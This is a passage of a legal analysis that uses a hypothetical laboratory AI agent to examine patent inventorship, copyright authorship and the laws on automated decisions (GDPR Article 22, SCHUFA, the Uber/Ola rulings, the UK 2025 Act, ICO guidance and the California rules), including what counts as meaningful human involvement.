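If the scientist only gives the agent a goal, such as finding a molecule that blocks a certain protein, she can argue that she is the only person involved, that the agent is her tool, and that she understood the molecules by the time the company applied for a patent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose a rule that would help her. They believe that nobody can reliably separate human from machine contributions in this kind of work, so they would treat the person who orchestrates the work and reduces the invention to practice as the inventor, even if the AI system supplied the pivotal insight. But this would change the law. Under existing precedent, a goal is not conception, and "a molecule that blocks this protein" describes a compound only by its activity. She could therefore be an inventor only because of something she did later.

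Her position improves if she designs the search around a particular chemical structure. She might know that a certain ring-shaped core fits the protein, fix that core, name two positions where the agent may attach other groups, and write down how to make the resulting molecules. Like Rideout, she then has a specific approach before the testing starts, and she can say that the screen only showed which versions work. Precedent supports this argument well if the patent claims the whole family of molecules with that core. The argument is weaker if the patent claims one molecule, because conception must include every feature of the claimed invention, and she never thought of the groups that the agent attached. She might reply that they were obvious once she had chosen the core, but the Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning for the sixth AZT patent. Whether she invented the single best molecule,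 which is probably the one the company wants to sell, is therefore an open question.

Under existing precedent, her claim to inventorship is strongest among these variants if she picks one of the agent's molecules and changes it, for example by replacing one group because she expects the liver to break down the original too quickly. Nobody had thought of the new structure before she drew it, and she need not know that it will work. The USPTO counted Marisa and Naz as inventors for a similar step in the example it has since withdrawn. The argument against her is that the rest of the molecule came from the agent. Chemists often become inventors by altering existing compounds, but the starting compound is usually public knowledge or the work of a person whom the patent can name, and the agent's molecule is neither. No court has settled how large the change must be, and her case is much weaker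 if the agent suggested the change.

Finally, suppose she changes nothing and only recognizes that one of the molecules is valuable. The AZT case seems to count against her, since Mitsuya and Broder were the first to see that AZT stopped HIV but did not count as inventors on the five treatment patents. But Lourie wrote separately that they were not inventors "because the invention had already been made", not because their contributions fell short. When an agent proposes a molecule, no person has made the invention yet, so the scientist would be the first to have the complete idea. The law is less settled here than in the other three variants. Her argument is stronger if she also sees a use that the agent missed, for instance that a molecule it listed as a painkiller could treat malaria, because she then conceived the new use herself, even if not the molecule.

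The scientist in the laboratory example set a goal and limits, and later recognized three results in a summary. Under precedent, setting the goal is not enough to make her an inventor, so her claim depends on whether recognizing the results is enough, which is unsettled. Carey (2025), in *How Agentic AI Is Testing The Limits Of Patent Law*, reached a similar view under the more permissive 2024 guidance, finding it "far from certain" that setting broad parameters or reviewing final outputs would qualify.

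### How far specialists disagree

*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) reports a survey about cases like these, which the three University of Turin researchers ran in August 2024. The 23 respondents, who were AI experts, intellectual property professors and young intellectual property professionals, read about six hypothetical inventions and rated whether the human researcher met the legal criteria for an inventor. The cases came in three pairs, and the human did more in the second case of each pair.

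| What the human did | Agreed that the human was an inventor | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT for a compact folding bicycle | 17% | 69% |
| Then told it to use a single frame and a folding fork | 30% | 35% |
| Set parameters and ranges for an AI simulation to improve an air disinfection device | 65% | 13% |
| Also selected a solution using additional criteria | 65% | 13% |
| Asked ChatGPT to improve a patented method for touchscreen gestures | 35% | 44% |
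| Then asked for specific edits | 44% | 39% |

The respondents were far from unanimous in every case. Even for the bicycle that came from a single prompt, about three in ten did not disagree that the human was an inventor. But with only 23 respondents, each accounts for about four percentage points, so the specific edits to the touchscreen method changed the answers of perhaps two people. The researchers call the survey a pilot and don't generalize from it.

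Respondents readily accepted the person who used the simulation as the inventor. That person chose the ranges and the AI system found the best values within them, much as in a search designed around a chemical structure. The conception standard poses a problem for this person, because the patent claim would include values that the AI system found. Respondents may have been more generous here because engineers have used simulations for decades, whereas asking a chatbot for a bicycle seems more like ordering a product than inventing one.

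Shchetynin and colleagues want companies and universities to file real patent applications with varying amounts of human contribution, disclose how they made each invention, and appeal any rejections until the courts decide how much human contribution inventorship requires. They describe one such attempt, in which Henry Perritt asked ChatGPT in November 2024 to design a system for finding products that infringe patents, and told the USPTO in a declaration how he had used AI. The final rejection, in March 2025, cited obviousness and ineligible subject matter but did not mention inventorship. Perritt may have contributed enough to qualify as the inventor, or the examiner may never have considered the question.

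### When no person conceived the whole claim

No American court seems to have ruled on who invented something that an AI system helped to find. Patent lawyers cite *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026) on this question, though the case is about railings. Fortress sued a competitor over two patents, and the lawsuit revealed that two employees of a Chinese company, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, had contributed to the design. Fortress added Lin to the patents but could not find Huang. A court can correct a list of inventors only after notice and a hearing for everyone concerned. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that on 2 April the Federal Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Lourie, held that this requirement applied to Huang. Because nobody could correct the list, both patents were invalid. According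 to Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, the company found Huang after the ruling and asked the USPTO to add him.

An AI system cannot be added to a patent as an inventor. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) considers a patent that names a human when an AI system in fact conceived the whole invention. The owner would have no lawful inventor to substitute and apparently no way to save the patent. This follows fairly directly from existing law, because neither the named person nor anyone else is an inventor.

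Inventorship is harder to settle when a human and an agent conceived a claim together, such as the scientist's core with the agent's groups attached. If the agent counts as an omitted coinventor, the patent has Huang's problem permanently. Volpe Koenig's *If AI can be rightfully named as a joint inventor* treats this result as a reason not to count the agent as a coinventor, and argues that the only coherent course is to regard AI as a tool. The Patent Act supports that view because it defines inventors as individuals, so an agent can't be an omitted inventor.

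But this argument proves only that no inventor is missing from the list, not that the scientist conceived the groups the agent attached. If conception must include every feature, the claim may contain a feature that no person conceived. A court could invalidate the claim, or it could decide that people conceive what their tools produce once they understand it, which would save many patents and make the conception test much easier to meet. The existing definition of conception doesn't clearly rule out either answer.

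### When a court decides, and what a mistake costs

The patent office presumes that the named inventors are the right ones, so inventorship usually comes up only when the owner sues and the defendant looks for a defense, which can be many years after the invention. According to Schwabe's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), Fortress's owner had the idea for the railing in 2013. The company sued in 2021 and lost its patents in 2026. On that timetable, a court would rule on the scientist's molecules around 2039.

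If a court finds the patent invalid, the company loses its exclusive right against everyone, not just the competitor it sued. A drug company could pay for years of clinical trials and then be unable to stop others from selling the molecule.

A court can also hold a patent unenforceable if the applicant deceived the patent office. In the AZT case, Novopharm accused Burroughs Wellcome of deliberately leaving out the NIH scientists as inventors. A company that knows its agent designed a molecule but names the scientist as the inventor could face the same accusation. An honest mistake about who conceived the invention is not deception, but it can still make the patent invalid.

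These risks also affect what a patent is worth before anyone sues. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that buyers and investors should price uncertainty over who invented something as a separate risk. Crowell & Moring advise defendants to use discovery, when each side must hand over documents, to find out how the patent's owner used AI.

### What would count as proof

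Courts ask for corroboration of an inventor's account of what she had in mind, preferably a document from the time that would have enabled a skilled person to make the invention. In the AZT case this was the draft patent application. The Federal Circuit emphasized that the draft was only evidence that conception had already happened. Lourie would have been stricter, requiring the corroboration to come from a source independent of the inventor and to establish the date.

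An agent's log can be excellent evidence of dates, which may be bad for the company. For example, the log might show that the structure of the best molecule first appeared in the agent's output at 3 a.m. on day 41, while the scientist's only note, from three days later, reads "three good hits, follow up". The log would then be evidence that she did not have the idea first, and her note would not prove that she understood the molecule when she read about it.

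The same log helps her if it contains her own idea. A prompt that sets out the core structure, the positions where groups may vary and a method of making the molecules is a detailed, dated record of her idea from before the results. For a molecule she changed, the best record is probably a dated drawing of the new structure with her reasons, signed by a colleague who saw it at the time. The company should also keep the agent's suggestions, or it will struggle to show that the change wasn't one of them.

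Carey recommends recording where people shaped an AI system's objectives, design or evaluation. That advice suited the 2024 guidance, which required a significant contribution. Under the current conception standard, a record of the objectives is much less useful, because an objective is only a goal. Crowell & Moring's advice fits this standard better. Like Nixon Peabody, the firm wants a human contribution behind each claim, and it adds that companies should record that contribution as it happens.

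### A human name on a machine's invention abroad

Other countries also require a human inventor, but they differ on what that person must have done. One of the clearest answers comes from a Swiss case about Thaler's food container. Thaler asked the patent office to name DABUS as the inventor, and offered himself as a fallback. According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2532/2024* (2025), the court rejected DABUS but accepted the fallback. A person can be the inventor if she contributes substantially to the AI process, recognizes the result as a patentable invention and applies for protection. Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* explains that Thaler qualified because he had trained DABUS, given it data and recognized what it produced. The patent office had argued that owning the system was not enough.

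The scientist could use part of this reasoning, since recognizing an invention counts toward inventorship in Switzerland. But she did not train the agent, so she would have to show that the goal, limits and data she gave it were a substantial contribution.

The German Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in June 2024. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, the court allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that he had directed an AI system to generate the invention. It held that a human contribution is sufficient if it significantly influenced the result, but didn't decide how intensive the contribution must be. They cite a critic, Kim, who says this makes the inventor a legal fiction because any human will do. The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a human inventor but doesn't check whether they named the right one.

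Shchetynin and colleagues explain that British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, meaning someone who contributed intellectually to its central idea rather than only providing money or administration. A scientist who designed the search around a chemical core might qualify more easily under this test than in the United States, because British courts look for the invention's central idea rather than every feature of a patent claim.

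Japan has taken the firmest position. In January 2025 its Intellectual Property High Court ruled that the Patent Act covers only inventions made by natural persons, so AI-generated inventions cannot be patented (Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, *AI Update*). Japan's Supreme Court later dismissed the appeal (News Express, *Only humans can be patent inventors, court rules*). A person who uses AI as a tool may still get a patent there, but Nishimura & Asahi (2025) note that how much the person must contribute is still under discussion.

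## Copyright: a test that asks about control over the output

Besides finding molecules, the laboratory agent may write text and code, such as a report on its screening or a program that ranks the candidates. Copyright law determines who owns them. Patent inventorship depends on who conceived the invention, which control over the process doesn't settle, but US copyright law tests for control directly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that copyright does not cover material where there is "insufficient human control over the expressive elements".

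Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines, sounds or code in which somebody puts an idea. It leaves ideas and facts free for everyone. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court described the author as the person who translates an idea into fixed, tangible expression. The relevant control is therefore control over how a work reads or looks, which is different from control over what a system may spend, open or delete.

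### Why a prompt gives too little control

The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments before it wrote its report, and about half discussed whether AI outputs can be copyrighted. Most of those who discussed prompts agreed that writing a simple one does not make someone an author, but they disagreed about long, detailed ones. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag thought that someone who gives enough detail for the output to reflect her own conception should count as its author. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something you like.

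The office took a position close to the Guild's, reasoning from cases in which one person commissions work from another. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program had to perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. The Ninth Circuit held she was not an author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man gave a printer a set of maps with specific directions for combining them. He was the author, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified. The office thinks a person prompting an AI system is like the woman in *S.O.S.*, since the system makes choices that go well beyond transcription.

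As an illustration, the U.S. Copyright Office prompted Google's Gemini to generate an image of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also included a long list of instructions about light, fog and focus. The image included the glasses and pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and it showed a human hand holding the newspaper. The system supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt didn't mention. When the office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

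Systems have become better at following instructions since then, which weakens the point about the missing wood. It weakens the point about the breed much less. Even a hundred-word prompt leaves out most of a picture, and somebody or something has to decide the rest, however well the system follows instructions.

The office also held that revising a prompt many times makes no difference. The Supreme Court decided in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that copyright doesn't reward effort, and the office compares each new prompt to another roll of the dice. The comparison is a little unfair because, unlike someone rolling dice, a person who has tried 200 prompts has usually learned what to ask for. This helps her get a picture she likes, but the system still works out the details.

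### What a person can add

A person can get copyright in an AI-assisted work by putting their own expression into it. Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Copyright Office registered the result because the outline of the mask, the stems and the leaves were still visible, but the registration covers only those parts. Another applicant gave an AI system his photograph and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The office refused to register the output because his photograph was no longer clearly perceptible in it.

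Selecting and arranging material can also be enough for copyright. Kashtanova had earlier made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with her own text and images from the AI image generator Midjourney. The office accepted copyright in the text and in her selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not in the pictures themselves. Choosing one output from several does not count as this kind of selection, and the office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

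Users can also modify an image after generating it. Midjourney lets them mark part of the image and regenerate only that part, for example to replace a trail through a meadow with a stream. The office accepts that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can give a person control over individual elements. Whether the changes are creative enough for copyright depends on the work.

Like the patent office in 2024, the Copyright Office declined to set a general threshold. In its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the office wrote that a human author must have "determined sufficient expressive elements", and it left "sufficient" to case-by-case analysis. It reasoned that the answer depends on each work and how it was made, so even a statute could not draw a much brighter line. Copyright applicants still have more guidance than inventors, because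 they have one fairly firm rule, that prompts alone are not enough, and worked examples that nobody has withdrawn. The rule depends on the technology. The office said that it might reach a different conclusion if prompts came to control expression more closely, and that more automation might strengthen its present conclusion.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: no human author at all

Stephen Thaler, who tried to patent DABUS's inventions, also tried to register copyright in a picture made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as the author. The US Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be authored "in the first instance" by a human being.

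The court relied on the text of the Copyright Act, much as the Federal Circuit had relied on the Patent Act. Several copyright provisions make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether an AI system's output can be copyrighted without a traditional contribution by a human author. The court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The denial leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place but doesn't make it binding on courts outside that circuit.

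Thaler had again presented his case in a way that avoided the harder question of how much a person must do. The trial judge noted that, by his own account, he had played no role in using the system to generate the picture, so the courts could reject his claim without answering that question. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* identifies it as the one courts will have to address in the next case.

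### *Allen v. Perlmutter*: at least 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four candidate images. He accepted one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

The Copyright Office agreed that Allen's retouching had added something creative, and offered to register the retouching if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. Allen wanted to register the whole picture. After the Office refused three times, he sued in federal court in Colorado, and in August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favor without a trial.

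His lawyers argue that the Copyright Act does not restrict the tools an author may use. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), they also say he meets even the office's own criteria, because the office acknowledged his input on the image's genre, tone, colors and style. They compare Midjourney to a camera and say the law has long protected works shaped partly by chance.

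The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, treats genre, tone and style as ideas, which thousands of different pictures could share. It compares Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. Midjourney's own instructions support the government's position. The company advises users to keep prompts short, and warns that anything they leave out will be random and that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

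Allen made his position harder to defend by refusing to show the office his prompts, saying this would be like explaining a magic trick. Without them, nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got. He didn't claim to have specified the number of figures, the dresses or the position of the lights.

The government seems to have the better argument about the picture as a whole. Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction* points out that if Allen won without giving up any part of it, he would apparently own creative details he may never have contemplated. But a ruling for the government might not settle much. The U.S. Copyright Office asks the judge to apply a deferential standard, under which he could uphold the refusal as reasonable without deciding where authorship begins. The Office also says the case does not concern newer models that let users edit an image step by step in plain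 English. With Midjourney in 2022, Allen could only accept or reject each image whole.

The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

### Cameras, splashes and luck

Allen's comparison with photography has a long history. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a photograph argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the photographer had posed his subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

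Many photographers control far less than that. A wildlife photographer may fix a camera to a tree and go home, and the picture depends on when a deer walks past. Jackson Pollock could not have predicted exactly where each drop of paint would land. If such people are authors, it seems odd to demand more of someone who has worked through hundreds of prompts. The National Law Review similarly objects that many artists make small accidents part of the piece.

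The U.S. Copyright Office considers how much control the artist had over the work, not whether the artist could predict the result. Jackson Pollock chose the colors, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. A wildlife photographer chooses the angle, the location and the exposure. In both cases the artist determined much of what we see, and the rest was left to chance. In the office's view, a person who prompts an AI system determines only a small part of the output.

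A photographer's copyright doesn't cover everything in the picture either. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), which the government cites against Allen, the First Circuit found that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose or clothes, because the photographer had only come across them.

An older doctrine supports Allen's position. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an appeals court suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, he may adopt the accident as his own. The office won't extend this to AI outputs. The engraver was already making the engraving when his hand slipped, whereas a person who only accepts a finished picture is more like a customer in a gallery. Daniel Gervais, one of the commenters, gave the example of a shopper who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one, which doesn't make her its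 painter.

This answer works well for someone who types one line and takes the first result, but less well for someone who spends weeks moving a picture towards something she has in mind. The office's reply to her is a judgment about how much control is enough. The deer photograph still establishes a useful point for agents, which is that a person can be the author of a work that a machine completed while she was asleep, provided that what she set up beforehand determined enough of the work's expression.

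### The agent's report and program

Suppose in week nine the laboratory agent writes both a 60-page report on its screening and the program that ranks the molecules. The scientist has only a weak claim to be the author of either. Her goal is an idea, and her limits determine which files the agent may open and how much it may spend, but not any sentence of the report or line of the code. She is in much the same position as the woman in *S.O.S. v. Payday*, who had at least told the programmers how to sort the data.

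The stop button lets her decide whether the agent keeps writing, but not what it writes. A publisher who can cancel a novel is not its author for the same reason. The weekly summary reaches her after the agent has done the work, so if she approves it, she is accepting expression that already exists. The office rejected the theory that adopting expression in this way makes someone its author. Supervision doesn't help her much more, since courts have held that supervising a work is not enough to make someone even a joint author.

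An agent also makes more decisions between the user's prompt and the final output than Midjourney does. The office considers it even clearer that a user lacks control when a system rewrites her prompt internally. An agent that plans its own report and writes the instructions for its sub-agents rewrites the prompt in this way at every stage.

Mukherjee and Chang would extend their proposal for inventors to copyright, so that the person who orchestrates the work owns it. That rule suits a scientist who spends a month arguing with an agent over a draft, but it fits the scientist in this case poorly because she was hardly involved and the log probably shows who wrote what.

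The company can't solve the problem by treating the agent as an employee. A company normally owns what its employees write at work, but the Copyright Office maintains that an AI system cannot produce a work made for hire, because the system is not an author and cannot enter into a contract. A competitor that obtained the report could therefore reprint it without infringing copyright, so the company would have to rely on secrecy and contracts.

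It can improve its position by having the scientist do some of the writing. If she drafts the methods section and the agent keeps her wording, she is the author of that section. If she rewrites the conclusions, or chooses and orders material from dozens of the agent's notes, copyright may cover her changes or her arrangement. She could also specify the program's code so completely that the agent only transcribes it, but that would save her little work.

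Partial human control protects more in copyright law than in patent law, where a single claim that no human conceived might invalidate the whole patent. The company can disclaim the agent's passages and keep the copyright in the human's. But if the agent's passages are more than trivial, the company has to disclose them when it registers the work. One court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another artist's material.

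Some other countries apply different tests. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court accepted a user as the author of an AI-generated image after he had chosen more than 150 prompts and made adjustments. Japanese guidelines list the number of attempts among the relevant factors, although the US Copyright Office considers it irrelevant. Neither approach would help a scientist who wrote one set of instructions and left. British law might help her, because a 1988 statute gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. Setting up a 90-day run looks like such an arrangement, but the scientist and her company might disagree about which of them had made it.

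## Decisions about people: where law has defined meaningful human involvement

The laboratory agent also rejects job applicants, which raises a legal question about how the company treats people rather than what it owns. Data protection law governs these decisions and has some of the most detailed definitions of human involvement in any field. It is also stricter than copyright law about human absence. A manager who is asleep when the agent rejects an applicant has not taken part in the decision, even though a photographer can be the author of a picture that her camera took while she slept.

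### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, divided this into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have one of these effects.

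A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by refusing them a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The applicants' rejections clearly count as similarly significant.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The only exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

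The word "solely" could have let companies avoid the article by having an employee approve everything the machine proposes. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalized in 2018, which require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

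Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has cited the European guidance in saying that safeguards can't be token gestures. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the system without penalty.

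### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency at its center. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

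If SCHUFA had been right, OQ would have had trouble getting an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had not made a decision. The lender might have owed her one but generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 this way, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

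The deciding evidence was the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU did not examine what the banks' employees did with the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) also points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description.

Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. But frequent agreement with a machine doesn't by itself show whether the person reviewed the cases. A loan officer who follows a score 98 percent of the time may have ignored the files, or may have read every one and found that the score was usually right. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and didn't say whether proof of careful review would have changed the result.

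The court also relied partly on the split between two companies, which left OQ without an explanation. In the laboratory example, one company both runs the agent and rejects the applicants, so a court has more reason to examine directly what the company's reviewers did.

### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done this eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the cases. In one, Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, on suspicion of fraud. In the other two, six British drivers sued Uber and three sued Ola in disputes over data.

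The drivers were asking for information. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, so the court had to determine whether the companies' decisions were automated.

Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the deactivations. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the reviews made a difference. Uber's process supposedly allowed its risk team to talk to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the block permanent. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that the hearing produced no examples or figures of this ever happening.

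Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found the reviews were "only a symbolic act". WageIndicator's summary says that every case involved meaningful human intervention, but that was the lower court's view and conflicts with the other accounts of the appeal. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers and that the evidence for the fourth was insufficient.

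According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. Their case depended less on human reviewers than on whether such decisions affected them significantly. Across the three cases, the court found that automated decisions included assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. This is relevant to agents because they often act in many small steps whose effects can add up. A system that assigns all of a driver's rides largely determines what he earns, even if losing one ride hardly matters to him.

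The SCHUFA and Uber cases suggest that a company may need evidence of how often its reviewers depart from the machine's recommendation and of what they did before agreeing with it. An agent's log can supply some of this evidence. If the log shows that a manager approved 400 rejections in six minutes, her job title will do little to show that her involvement was meaningful.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

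In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the plan as a move away from the general ban on automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would abandon the model of a ban with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would also let companies use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

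The member states were less keen, and by March 2026 a first draft in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October. The Council then had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

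The dispute is mainly about when a company may automate a decision, and much less about how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. SCHUFA and the Uber ruling would therefore probably remain useful on the second question even if the Commission's position prevailed.

### The UK definition, word by word

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines human involvement, which the GDPR does not. The relevant provisions took full effect on 5 February 2026 and replace Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

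The word "no" makes this a fairly low bar on its face, because a person doesn't need to have made most of the decision as long as some of their involvement was meaningful. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability or performance at work. The involvement must also be "in the taking of the decision" in question, so a later appeal doesn't count. The Act treats appeals separately, as "human intervention".

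With Parliament's approval, a minister may also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Parliament could therefore approve a precise threshold for human involvement in hiring decisions without passing another Act.

The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If the laboratory agent held each rejection for 24 hours so that the scientist could object, and she never looked, she would have had that opportunity without being meaningfully involved in any decision. Some definitions of human oversight also require only the ability to intervene, which is much easier for the operator of a continuous agent to provide than meaningful involvement.

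ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making published on 31 March, fills in much of what the Act leaves open. A human reviewer should

1. assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
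5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and companies should record how reviewers did so. On timing, it uses "must" rather than "should". A human must be involved before the company applies the decision to anyone, while the decision can still be changed. Human involvement in designing or building the system isn't enough, because that happens long before any decision about a real person.

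In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement, even though the system collected all the evidence and prompted the review.

The guidance is not final. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expected that code later in the year. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

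Failing the test also has lighter consequences for British companies than for companies in the EU. The ICO describes the reform as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). A company may now generally automate significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them respond, obtain a human review and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership.

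### California's three requirements

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its own rules in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that technology. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, the latter meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

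Human involvement requires three things of the reviewer. She must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyze that output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. And she must have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

The California definition doesn't use the word "meaningful", but these requirements cover much of what that word implies. The second one excludes a reviewer who could have examined the output but didn't. Unlike the ICO's draft, the definition doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to understand the system's limitations and risks, though it would be hard to interpret an output well without knowing something about when it is likely to be wrong.

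An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a manager uses as a key factor. The agency removed this provision in 2025. A lender whose employees satisfy all three requirements is therefore outside the California rules even if they rely heavily on a score, whereas in Europe the score itself may still be an automated decision under SCHUFA.

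### The rejected applicants

In the laboratory example, the agent sends the rejections before the scientist learns of them from a weekly summary. None of the three laws would treat this as human involvement in the decisions. Her stop button doesn't change that, because she could end the run but didn't consider any applicant. The goal and limits she wrote beforehand don't count either, because they are part of the system's design. The laws differ mainly in what the company must do next.

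In the EU, the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent is a poor choice, because someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse. The contract exception is more promising. The 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer that may need automation to produce a shortlist because it receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically sort them by hand. Oddly, the volume that makes human review difficult can also excuse the company from providing it before the decision. The company would struggle to use this argument if only 200 people applied to the laboratory.

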